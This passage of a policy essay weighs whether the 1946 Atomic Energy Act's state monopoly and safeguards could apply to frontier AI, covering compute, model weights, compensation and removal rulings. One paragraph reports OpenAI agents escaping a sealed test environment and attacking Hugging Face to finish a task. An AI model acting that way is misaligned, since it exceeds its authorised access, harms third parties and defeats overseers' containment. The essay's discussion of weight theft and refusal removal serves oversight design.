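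The atomic record supports part of this. Congress ended the ban on private reactors after eight years but kept the monopoly on weapons, so the record counts mainly against state control of civilian uses. Thierer's worry about government shares in AI companies is also stronger than his general argument suggests, because a government that owned half of an AI company would profit from its sales while deciding whether its products were safe. A similar conflict of duties helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission. Competition also mattered in the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI at once, and Anthropic could refuse the government's terms and go to court. Neither would have been possible if a single state agency held every frontier model.

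In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Sunstein (2026) proposes a commission that would regulate AI but not own it. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, favors five commissioners with a chair because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head. The commission could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is unsure whether it should license models or whether the companies should fund it. In some cases it might have to consult the Secretary of Defense, but the Secretary would have no right of appeal like the one the Military Liaison Committee gained in 1946.

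Sunstein would like the commissioners to be independent but doubts that Congress can still make them so. He writes that the Supreme Court has recently rejected the idea of independent agencies, except for the Federal Reserve Board and possibly a few others. As a substitute, he suggests that the President publicly promise not to remove commissioners without cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

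### Who would be in charge

The table compares the present arrangements and the main proposals on the five questions of control from 1945. "Open" means the proposal does not settle the point.

| | Who owns the models | Who trains and runs them | Who has custody of the weights | Who decides on use | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2026 | Companies | Companies | Companies, with some copies on government systems | Companies and customers, within the terms of use | Company boards and auditors; agencies and courts under general laws |
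| Genesis Mission | Government owns computers and data; ownership of models varies | Energy Department, contractors and partners | Energy Department for its own models | Energy Department | White House; Congress through the budget |
| 2024 call for a Manhattan-style programme | Companies | Companies under federal contract | Open | Open | Open |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Companies, with nationalisation an option to study | Companies | Companies, with weights available to officials on request | Companies, once they comply with testing | Energy Department, which reports to Congress |
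| Daalder's purchase of Anthropic | European Union | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Ackerman's confiscation | US government | The President's choice, under the law he cites | The President's choice | The President's choice | Congress and the courts |
| Thierer's private market | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies and customers | Agencies and courts under general laws |
| Sunstein's commission | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, within its rules and emergency orders | The commission, with review by courts |

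Two of the proposals would put a civilian body in charge of oversight. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill chooses the Energy Department, and Sunstein's plan chooses a new commission. Neither proposal would give that body a model to run. The calls for a national programme or for public ownership are much vaguer about who would take charge. The 2024 panel gave the Secretary of Defense a part in supplying its programme but did not name a manager. The European Union is a civilian institution, but it has no single commander who could order a model into use. Under the law Ackerman cites, the President could give the models to the Commerce Department, the Army or an intelligence agency.

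If Congress nationalised a company without naming the holder, the officials already closest to the subject would have a head start, as the War Department did in October 1945. In 2026 those officials include the Director of National Intelligence, a Pentagon under secretary and the director of the NSA. The 1946 debate was about soldiers and civilians, and intelligence agencies had no such place in it. Clayton is a civilian, so he would pass the test Truman set for the commissioners. But intelligence agencies work in secret by habit and by law, and a frontier model held by one could be harder for the public to examine than anything Groves ran after August 1945.

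A law settling who controls frontier AI would be hard to pass before 2029. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. He thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, because several Republicans want action and four in five Americans favour safety rules even if they slow development. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, including about 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin expects more from narrow measures with support in both parties, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights from theft. He thinks China may already be stealing them.

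The administration can move sooner than Congress. Its officials were discussing shares in AI companies by June, and the Super Intelligence Force will advise Trump on the federal role by February.

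## Owning the critical material: plutonium compared with chips and model weights

A government that wanted to own frontier AI would first have to specify what to take. Congress could easily choose fissile material in 1946, because nobody could build a bomb without it.

Fissile material was also unusually easy for the government to own. It was a scarce metal, so officials could lock it up and weigh it. The government already owned the few enormous plants that produced it, and no business yet depended on it, so hardly anyone lost anything when Congress made all of it the Commission's property.

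AI has two possible counterparts to plutonium, the compute used to train a model and the weights that training produces. Compute is physical and hard to hide, as plutonium plants were, but much of the economy already uses it. Weights are closer to the plutonium itself because they are the dangerous product, but anyone who has the files can copy them.

### Compute

The largest data centres are about as hard to conceal as Hanford was. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest in November 2026 was the Anthropic and Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computers can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. xAI's Colossus 2 came next at 946 megawatts, then OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824. Microsoft expects to finish a site in Wisconsin in 2028 that will be more than twice the size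 of New Carlisle.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. These estimates are much less precise than plutonium accounts, which are accurate to about a kilogram, but a government that could demand records would do much better than outsiders can.

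Ownership is fairly concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. A state that wanted most of the world's AI chips could therefore get them from five American companies.

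A monopoly on chips could fail by missing only a small share of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's stock in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, a unit of compute based on an Nvidia chip. The largest data centre in September 2024 had 100,000, according to Epoch AI. A monopoly that held 99% of the world's stock would still miss at least 150,000, which is more than that data centre had. By contrast, 1% of the plutonium at the end of 1946 was less than half of what one bomb needed.

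Compute also fails the test of having little commercial use. Google and Meta run their advertising and recommendation systems on these chips, and cloud companies rent them to thousands of customers. A government that owned them all would run a large part of the internet.

The Act's lighter rules for ordinary uranium would suit chips better. Those rules left uranium in private hands, subject to licences and reports, and covered anything "peculiarly essential" to making fissile material. Chips are needed to make a frontier model, roughly as uranium was needed to make plutonium.

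### Weights

The largest open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company MoonshotAI announced in July 2026. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. American companies don't usually publish the size of their best models, so Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for them.

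At one byte per parameter, the whole model is a 2.8-terabyte file, and at two bytes it is 5.6 terabytes. Either version fits on one large hard drive. The smaller file would take about 37 minutes to copy over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection. The plutonium in one Nagasaki bomb was also portable, but an inventory could have revealed its theft. Copying weights leaves the original unchanged, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing.

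A stolen copy of a model's weights is also more useful to a thief than a stolen bomb design was. The Soviet Union still had to build its own version of Hanford to make plutonium, whereas the expensive work of training a model is already done when its weights are stolen. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 of them, or about five ordinary servers, could hold a model of Kimi K3's size. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but a hostile government or a criminal group might not need to do that.

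Plutonium also cannot escape on its own, but an AI agent might. In War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons compares AI safety with surety, the Pentagon's term for keeping American nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. She describes how OpenAI's agents, during a test in July 2026, got out of a sealed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face to finish their task. A custodian of frontier AI would have to guard against such escapes as well as theft of the weights.

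| Condition | Fissile material, 1946 | Compute, 2026 | Model weights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Yes | More than 15 million H100-equivalents | Only until someone copies them |
| Physical | Yes | Yes, and the big sites are visible from space | A file of a few terabytes |
| Countable | To about a kilogram | Roughly from outside, better with company records | No reliable way to count copies |
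| Made in a few state-owned plants | Yes | A few large owners, nearly all private | Several developers, nearly all private |
| Little commercial use | Yes | No | No |

### Rewriting the definition

The Act's definition of fissile material worked because it relied on a physical test, and any competent laboratory would get the same answer. The Commission could also extend the definition to new substances. An AI law would need a similar definition, and there are three obvious ways to write one.

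Suppose an American company rents chips from a cloud provider and trains a large model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computer networks. The company then uses that model's answers to train a much smaller one that is nearly as good.

"Critical material" means any processor at least as fast as an H100, and any other processor the Commission determines can train a frontier model.

Under this version the government would own the chips the company rents, and could refuse to lease them for the project. But if it did lease them, the company would own both models and could sell them to anyone. The definition would also cover every fast chip used to choose advertisements. It would miss slower chips, which can do the same work in larger numbers, and designers would soon make chips that fall below the threshold, as they have before. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists the H800 and H20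 among the chips that Nvidia and AMD designed around American export controls.

Buying the chips would also be expensive. At a guess of $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which is probably low, the chips that the five big American owners held at the end of 2025 would cost more than $100 billion, about three times as much as the Manhattan Project.

**Training compute.** "Critical material" means any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model derived from it.

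The compute threshold is the one California uses in its 2025 law on frontier AI. This version would give the government the company's large model, along with harmless large models, but would not cover chips. The company could avoid it by stopping training just below the threshold. Officials would also have to depend on the company's own logs, because they can't tell from the finished file how much compute went into it, and a data centre may run many jobs at once.

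Whether the law covers the smaller model depends on the meaning of "derived". A modified copy of the large model clearly qualifies, but a new model trained on the large one's answers contains none of its weights. If the new model counts as derived, so might any model trained on web pages that an AI helped to write. If it doesn't, the company keeps a dangerous model that the law was meant to cover.

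The line would also lose its meaning quickly. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The largest data centre in September 2024 had 100,000 of them and would have needed about twelve days at full speed to reach 10²⁶ operations. On Epoch AI's figures, the record has since doubled every seven months, so the largest site is now about thirteen times as powerful and would need less than a day. Real training runs slower than full speed, but the trend is the same, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb did not fall thirteenfold in two years.

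Under a definition based on tested capability, "critical material" means any model that the Commission determines can break into well-defended networks without human help or do anything comparably dangerous.

This is the closest to the 1946 wording, because it names the danger and not the means of producing it. Both of the company's models would fall under it, whatever their size. But the answer would depend on the test. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by four months on Epoch AI's general index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six or seven months. The essay *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. Scientists in 1946 did not disagree in this way about whether plutonium would sustain a chain reaction.

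The timing is worse, because a model exists, and someone may have copied it, before anybody can test it. A company that would lose its model if the model passed the test would also have a good reason to test late or badly.

If an open-weight model reached the capability threshold for state ownership six months after the best closed one, every copy on a private computer would become government property. The 1946 Act gave people sixty days before unauthorised possession of fissionable material became a crime. Compensating the owners of the copies would cost little, since the fair price of a file that anyone can download is almost nothing, but finding the copies would be nearly impossible.

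The capability test, chips and a compute threshold would not work well as rules about ownership. The capability test best describes what is dangerous, and chips are the easiest to find. Officials could use a compute threshold to decide which developers to question, since a mistaken question does much less harm than a mistaken confiscation.

### How long a lead lasts

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945. The comparable gaps in AI are much shorter.

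| Leader and follower | Length of lead |
|---|---|
| United States over the Soviet Union, first atomic test | 49 months |
| United States over Britain, first atomic test | 87 months |
| Closed over open-weight models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Closed over open-weight models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| American over Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

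The last row, from Epoch AI, is the fairest comparison with the Soviet bomb because it measures one rival state against another. The open-weight figures measure how long it takes before anyone in the world can have a similar model for free, a kind of spread that had no equivalent in the 1940s.

The AI figures also come from a market in which companies sell access to their best models, so competitors can study the answers and train on them. A state that kept its model secret would close off that route and might lengthen its lead. But its lead might shrink if a single government programme improved its models more slowly than several competing companies do. Nobody has good evidence on which effect would be larger. Even if the open-weight lag were twice what Epoch measures, it would be about a sixth of the American lead over the Soviet Union.

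A lead this short is a problem for legislators. Four months passed between the May–Johnson bill reaching Congress and Truman endorsing its replacement, and the Act took another six months. At the current pace, anyone could download a model as capable as the one that prompted an AI law before Congress had agreed on the law's text.

A seized model would lose its value quickly. Plutonium from 1946 could still be used in bombs thirty years later, but a government that took the best closed model in November 2026 could expect a free equivalent around March 2027 if the average lag held. To stay ahead, the government would have to take over all development of new models, including the staff and the supply of new chips, and keep paying for data centres that double in size every seven months.

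The case for a monopoly depends on its purpose. The 1946 monopoly was meant partly to keep other countries from catching up and partly to keep fissile material out of private hands at home. The Soviet test in 1949 ended hope of the first but did not undermine the second, because it did not make plutonium any easier for American companies to get. With AI, a rival's success can defeat both purposes, because the rival may publish its model weights and American companies can then download them. I think this is the most serious objection to copying the 1946 monopoly.

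A lead of a few months can still be worth having. If a new model can find flaws in most of the world's software, six months is enough time to fix many of them before criminals get the same ability. Gibbons notes that Anthropic first shared Claude Mythos 5 with a limited group so they could fix such flaws. Anthropic did this while keeping the model, which suggests that the government needs early access but not necessarily ownership.

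### Does the nuclear model apply?

Supporters of the nuclear model, including Daalder, mostly cite the danger of AI. Others focus on international rules. Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind has proposed an arrangement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which only states with good enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips, the part of AI that most resembles a nuclear plant.

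A September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which Minval carried in Russian translation, describes Belfield's plan but argues that the nuclear record is a poor template. Its reasons are that inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI, and that private companies with strong commercial motives build AI faster than governments can regulate it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the article, adds that models can be adapted as well as copied. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* similarly argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, differs too much from nuclear technology for the analogy to guide policy.

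The *Foreign Affairs* article also expresses doubt that nuclear controls worked as well as their admirers think. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes largely because of the cost, and South Korea and Taiwan gave up theirs under American pressure. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to get the bomb and did. If expense prevented much of the spread that people credit the rules with preventing, the lesson for AI is discouraging. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so the rules alone would have to stop models from spreading.

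Daalder and his critics can both be right about most of this, because his claim is about how dangerous AI is and theirs is about how well anyone can keep track of it. A technology could be too dangerous for private ownership and still be unsuited to a state monopoly. Gibbons comes closest to saying so. She thinks the models deserve the same protection as nuclear weapons if they are as dangerous as some experts claim, but she doubts that this is possible when the models are spreading and improving.

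LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than international agreements. On that view, the 1946 Act is a more useful precedent than the later treaties, even though its central provision applies poorly to AI.

### Paying the owners

The federal government started the bomb project and ran it throughout. Mint calls this the most crucial difference from AI and says it makes the two "polar opposites". A government that wanted a monopoly on frontier AI would have to take private property on a scale with no American precedent in peacetime, and pay for it.

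The Act also promised "just compensation", but Congress expected to pay very little. The Commission's own employees would judge compensation claims for patents, and could consider what an invention had cost its owner and how much federal money had gone into it. For uranium from public land, the Commission would pay the cost of finding and mining it plus a profit, but nothing for its value in the ground.

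These rules would not make an AI company cheap to take over. Federal money paid for little of the leading models, and courts normally award the market value of what the government takes, not its cost. Anthropic alone was worth at least $1.27 trillion after its listing, around forty times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. The Act let the government take land and plants at once and settle the price later. An owner who disputed the Commission's figure got half of it and sued for the rest. If the Commission valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion, the government would owe $635 billion before any lawsuit began.

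A government that bought the company would not get most of the computers it uses either. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic and OpenAI mainly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Outside investors own part of some data centres, and other data centres are security for loans. To train the next model, the government would have to pay the cloud companies for their computers too, or keep renting them.

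Taking only the weights would be cheaper, but the government would have to make sure that the company had deleted all its own copies. Plutonium did not raise this problem, because the university chemist no longer had her ten grams once she handed them back.

The government might owe much less if it only wanted a copy of the weights. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled on secret pesticide data that Monsanto had given to federal regulators. It held that trade secrets are property, and that the government could owe compensation if it had promised to keep them confidential and then used them for a competitor's benefit. Monsanto had no such claim for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed that use. Weights would probably count as trade secrets too. A law that told developers in advance that they must deposit a copy before selling a model would therefore have a better chance than a seizure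 of avoiding a huge bill, but it would not give the government a monopoly.

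## Which 1946 safeguards would work for a state-held AI

If the US government comes to hold a frontier model, whether by buying a company, requiring developers to deposit their models or training its own, someone in government will have to decide who may train the model further, copy it and use it. The 1946 Act handled the same problem with bombs by dividing power among a civilian commission, the armed forces, the President, Congress and a group of scientists. Congress aimed each safeguard at a particular danger, and several safeguards depended on physical facts about bombs or on a reading of the Constitution that the Supreme Court has since abandoned.

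### Several people at the top

Congress chose five commissioners because it feared what one person might do, whether a general like Groves or the powerful administrator in the May–Johnson bill. Five people are less likely than one to act on a whim, and a member who loses a vote can explain their objections to the President or Congress. This helped in 1949, when Truman heard why three of the five commissioners opposed an all-out programme for the hydrogen bomb before he overruled them. Having five members helped less when most of them agreed, as in 1956, when the Commission approved the Detroit reactor and kept its safety advisers' doubts from the public.

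AI strengthens the case for requiring several people to agree. Gibbons, in her War on the Rocks article, compares the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman to decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She adds that members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. A single director of a state-held model would be as free to decide as a company head and would also have the government's powers.

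A new law could therefore require a vote of the commissioners before certain steps, such as starting a large training run, letting a copy of the weights leave the building, or changing what the model will refuse to do. Engineers could enforce part of this rule by encrypting the weights and using a known method to split the key into five parts, one for each commissioner, so that at least three commissioners would be needed to unlock them. The protection would be incomplete, because the computers that run the model need the weights in usable form, and the people who maintain those computers might be able to copy them.

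### What the Supreme Court has left of an independent commission

The Act let the President remove commissioners only for cause, which protected those who gave him unwelcome answers. It is hard to find a dispute in which this rule changed the outcome, because Presidents got their way on the hydrogen bomb and on custody of atomic weapons without dismissing anyone.

Another law used the same three grounds, inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, from dismissal. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two FTC members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of the three grounds. He told them that keeping them on would not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered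 the government to reinstate her.

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, that the officers below him exercise it on his behalf, and that he can answer for them only if he can dismiss them at will. He considered the FTC's work executive because the agency writes rules with the force of law, decides cases itself, and sues in federal court.

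The Atomic Energy Commission had close equivalents of all three. It issued safety regulations, granted and revoked licences, and could ask a court for an injunction under section 16. It also held weapons, which involves the President's separate role as Commander in Chief. If Congress created an AI commission with similar powers today, the President could almost certainly dismiss its members at will.

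A body that only looked after the government's own model might get round this. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties", and such a body would not be acting against private parties. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power, which leaves the argument some chance. But it would probably fail for a model that the armed forces wanted to use.

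The exceptions are narrow. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the rule that Federal Reserve governors can be removed only for cause, citing the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which an AI commission could not claim. Roberts left open the status of certain specialised courts, such as the Tax Court. He also accepted that some bodies have no executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers only to investigate and inform. The Court did not say whether the President can directly dismiss lower officials, such as a commission's chief scientist or head of security. According to the ABA Journal, Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger considers the opinion's language "extraordinarily broad" and thinks it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

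If Congress wrote removal for cause into an AI law anyway, the courts would probably strike out that clause and leave the rest in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The President would then control a powerful body that Congress had meant to be independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, and the three dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given existing agencies so much power had it known the President would control them. Gorsuch added that Congress might need enough votes to override a veto to take the power back. The drafters of an AI law should therefore assume that the President can dismiss every commissioner on his first day.

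According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require the Senate's consent to appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision (a quorum), a large majority for certain votes, and fixed procedures. A quorum would suit a commission that holds a model, as long as the law makes inaction the safe result. Suppose no copy of the weights could leave without three votes from a five-member commission. If the President dismissed three members, the commission could not approve a copy until he had filled a seat, which normally takes the Senate's consent. The rule would be useless if he could order the transfer himself, as section 6 of the 1946 Act allowed.

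Roberts's reasoning deserves some weight even from people who dislike the result. He wrote that when officials use their power badly, the public should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". The White House made much the same complaint in 1945, when it objected that the May–Johnson bill would create a commission the President could not direct.

### Advisers who can warn

The General Advisory Committee guarded against officials who did not understand the science. It did its job in 1949 by advising against developing the hydrogen bomb, but it could not appeal when Truman decided to go ahead, and the Commission later used Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb as a charge against him.

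AI makes this safeguard more important, because the first people to see a dangerous capability will usually be the engineers who work with the model. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers how a government could run a single project to build AI that matches people at every kind of thinking, but takes no position on whether it should. She proposes a channel for dissent that must resolve complaints, with a representative who speaks for complainants so they can stay anonymous. She would also consider protecting employees who disclose a danger if they reasonably believe that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely. That test is easier to meet than the "substantial and specific danger" standard in an existing law.

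She also proposes a board of technical experts with authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models. She was writing before the ruling, which would now let the President dismiss the board's members, because the power to stop the project looks executive. Congress would have to choose between a board that can order a halt but whose members the President can dismiss, and one that can only investigate and warn but whose members he perhaps cannot dismiss.

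A law might get some of the benefit of both by attaching a consequence to the warning. If the advisers reported that a model had crossed a stated danger line, the law could suspend further training until the President signed an order to continue. He could sign it the same afternoon, but he would have to do so in his own name after seeing the warning, and a copy would go to Congress. Nobody has tested such a rule in court, and a President could argue that it indirectly gives the advisers executive power.

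### The armed forces' right of appeal

The Military Liaison Committee guarded against the risk that the Atomic Energy Commission would build the wrong weapons or too few. The committee's right to information probably mattered more than its right of appeal. The largest dispute, over custody of the weapons in 1948, reached Truman through Forrestal, who as Secretary of Defense could have raised it with him without that right of appeal.

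The Committee also decided for itself which matters related to military applications. In 1946 this left much outside its reach, because radioactive materials for hospitals were separate from bombs. But the same frontier model can be used to plan a cyberattack and to help a doctor read a scan, so the officers could reasonably treat every change to it as a military matter. They would then have the power that Vandenberg first proposed in March 1946 and gave up in April. To avoid this, a new law would have to limit the officers' rights to particular uses, such as choosing targets or defending military networks.

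The 1946 Act also let the armed forces appeal the Commission's decisions to the President, but it gave nobody a similar appeal against the armed forces. An AI commission's safety staff may need a right of appeal more than military officers do, since the Secretary of Defense can already speak to the President at any time.

### Keeping the user away from the weights

Under the Act, the Commission made and held the bombs, and the armed forces were to use them. This kept usable weapons out of officers' hands for about four years, until Presidents began to hand over the nuclear capsules. A crew cannot drop a bomb that is still in the Commission's vault, so a President who wanted the bombs ready for use had to give up that separation.

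A government department can use a model without ever having its weights. It can send a question to computers that the holder runs and get an answer back, as millions of people do with commercial models. The holder can see each request, refuse it and keep a record. The 1946 safeguard of separating the holder from the user is easier to keep with AI than it was with bombs, because it reduces readiness much less.

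The Act did not separate the maker of the bombs from their holder. This hardly mattered, because a plutonium core does the same thing whoever cast it. Separation matters a great deal for AI because the people who train a model influence what it will refuse to do, as the appeals court pointed out in the Anthropic case. They might also train it to favour a particular person or group in ways that ordinary testing would miss. Hastings-Woodhouse wants internal auditors and a risk monitoring team that is separate from the people who manage the risks. A state-held model would also need some testers who work for neither its makers nor its holder.

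### Consent that runs out

Congress required the President to consent to bomb production each year so that it would not continue out of habit. The stockpile still grew almost a thousandfold between 1947 and 1959, but the rule made an elected official responsible for that growth.

An authority that lapses unless renewed is worth copying, but a year is too long for AI. Anyone may be able to download the equivalent of a new closed model about four months after its release, so a year-long authorization would outlast the lead it was meant to protect.

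Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a better schedule for the technical teams' reports to the project's leaders. The teams would report regularly, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever the model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance or its "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute counts improvements in method as well as the number of calculations. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Presidential consent could follow the same schedule. Each order would cover training up to a stated amount, and the project would have to stop there until the President signed again.

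Requiring the President to sign each order would still restrain only the people below the President. A President who wanted a faster programme would sign them all, as Truman and Eisenhower did.

### Congress and the waiting period

The 1946 Act required the commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", which guarded against the commission hiding decisions behind its own security rules. The Joint Committee became an advocate for the programme, but it also forced the Pentagon to take the safety of bombs at allied bases seriously. The Slaughter ruling limits how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal by the President, but Congress keeps its right to information. A well-informed committee is therefore more valuable now than in 1946, when the commissioners had some protection.

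A committee could not have a veto, however. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress cancel an official's decision without passing a new law. Roberts cited the case in *Slaughter*, noting that there had been nearly 300 such provisions. Congress can instead require officials to report a decision and wait before acting on it, as the 1946 Act did with industrial licences. The Act's ninety days would be far too long for a request from the armed forces. Ten might give members enough time to question the Secretary of Defense before a copy of the weights left the commission, and the wait could be shorter in declared emergencies.

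Members would also need better information than the old Joint Committee, which depended largely on what officials and contractors told it. A state-held model could keep an automatic record of what each agency asked and what the model did, and the committee's staff could search it. The Act kept the parties nearly equal on the committee, but it gave the minority no right to demand a document or publish a disagreement. A new law should give the minority both rights, because a committee that meets in secret has few outside critics and its own members are likely to be the most useful ones.

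### The Pentagon asks for the weights

Suppose a civilian commission with the powers of the 1946 Act holds the weights of a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Pentagon's Cyber Command, which defends American military networks and attacks foreign ones, asks for a copy.

The first steps work as Congress intended. The request concerns a military application, so the commission has to consult the liaison committee. The commissioners offer to let Cyber Command use the model on the commission's own computers, and the officers reply that they cannot depend on another agency in a war. They conclude that the refusal is adverse to the Pentagon's responsibilities and refer the dispute to the Secretary of Defense. In 1946 either of two Secretaries could have taken it to the President, but now only one can. The Secretary agrees with the officers, and so does the President.

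Section 6 of the 1946 Act lets the President direct the delivery of "such quantities" of weapons as he thinks necessary. That wording starts to fail when he uses it to order an AI's weights. When Truman sent nine capsules to Guam, the Air Force could use no more than nine bombs. But Cyber Command could put one copy of the weights on every large computer it owned, so an order for one copy would in effect be an order for as many as the Pentagon wanted.

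The rule on production fails in a similar way. The Act forbids anyone to make a weapon without the commission's authority, and the commission itself needs the President's consent. Applied to a model's weights, the rule would either treat a technician who backs up the file as having made a weapon or, if a copy doesn't count as a weapon, let the Pentagon copy the file freely.

Section 6 also lets the President authorise the armed forces to make weapons. In 1946 they would have needed plutonium, all of which belonged to the Commission. If Cyber Command had the weights, a small team there could train the model further, remove its refusals and produce a new model that nobody at the commission had tested. Whether the commission had any rights over it would depend on how the law defined a derived model.

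Another difficulty is that the military could use a transferred AI for purposes other than the one it requested. An atomic bomb has one use, so the 1946 Act did not need to check what the armed forces did with it beyond who ordered the attack. But the copy that Cyber Command wants for use on foreign networks could also search Americans' messages or write propaganda.

Finally, the President could order the military to return a bomb, and the Commission would know when it had the bomb back. If the Pentagon returned a disk of model weights, it could keep a copy, and an inspector would have to examine every computer that had ever held the file to be sure it had not.

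Section 10 of the 1946 Act, on restricted data, is the one part written for things that people can copy. Its background checks and long prison terms are meant to control the people who have the information, because the law cannot control the information itself. A law for model weights would have to borrow from this section as much as from the rules on plutonium. But the secrecy rules deter only people who think they will be caught, and they had no force against a transfer that the President had ordered.

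A new law would therefore do better to distinguish between kinds of access than between quantities.

| What the Pentagon gets | What the commission can still do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model on the commission's computers | See requests, refuse them, keep records, cut off access | The commission learns about secret operations, and the connection might fail in a war |
| An encrypted copy that runs only on approved chips at a Pentagon site | Let the key expire | Pentagon engineers would have the chips and might defeat the lock |
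| A full copy | Inspect, if the Pentagon lets it | Nobody can limit further copies, uses or training |

The first kind should be the normal one. Cyber operations rarely need the weights near the target, because a model in a data centre can send its commands over a network. The commission could staff a separate secure site with people cleared to see the requests, as servicemen and civilians worked side by side at the bomb storage sites. The second kind resembles the coded locks on nuclear weapons, and it might serve as a reserve for wartime. If the President insists on a full copy, the law could require him to sign an order that names the purpose, the place and an end date, and forbids further training without a second order. He would have to send the order to Congress at once. These conditions would not stop a Pentagon that was determined to cheat, but they would make cheating an offence,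 and the Pentagon's engineers would know that.

### The case for military or intelligence control

The Pentagon would reply that these safeguards involve too much procedure for a tool it may need within minutes, and that it should hold the model itself. The first of its three arguments is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, a research organisation, that companies may need the government's help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights. The armed forces and the National Security Agency already have guarded sites, separate networks and counterintelligence staff. A new civilian commission would have to build all of this while foreign agencies were trying to get in.

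Speed matters too. Hamilton, whom Roberts quotes in Slaughter, listed "activity, secrecy, and dispatch" among the qualities that a government loses when several people share the top post. A hostile state could use a model to attack power stations or hospitals faster than five commissioners could meet. Intelligence agencies also have some experience of moving urgent news quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a warning system set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

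The armed forces also have a well-understood chain of command, with legal advisers and courts-martial. Nichols's worry about a task with two masters would apply if a commission's engineers and a general disagreed during an attack.

These are good reasons for military use and for military help with security, but weaker reasons for military custody. Servicemen guarded the early storage sites while the Commission had custody of the bombs, and the armed forces could guard a data centre on the same terms. The need for speed applies to defending a network but hardly at all to deciding whether to train a more powerful model, since training takes weeks or months anyway. The chain of command speeds up orders by reducing the number of people who can object to them, which helps in defending a power station but is a serious fault if the order itself is dangerous.

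### A leader who needs few people

The 1946 safeguards were designed mainly to prevent misuse by people below the President. Truman worried about a "dashing lieutenant-colonel", and Congress gave the President the last word on production, delivery and appeals so that an elected civilian could overrule the officers. Some recent research on AI addresses the opposite risk, that the person at the top may misuse the technology.

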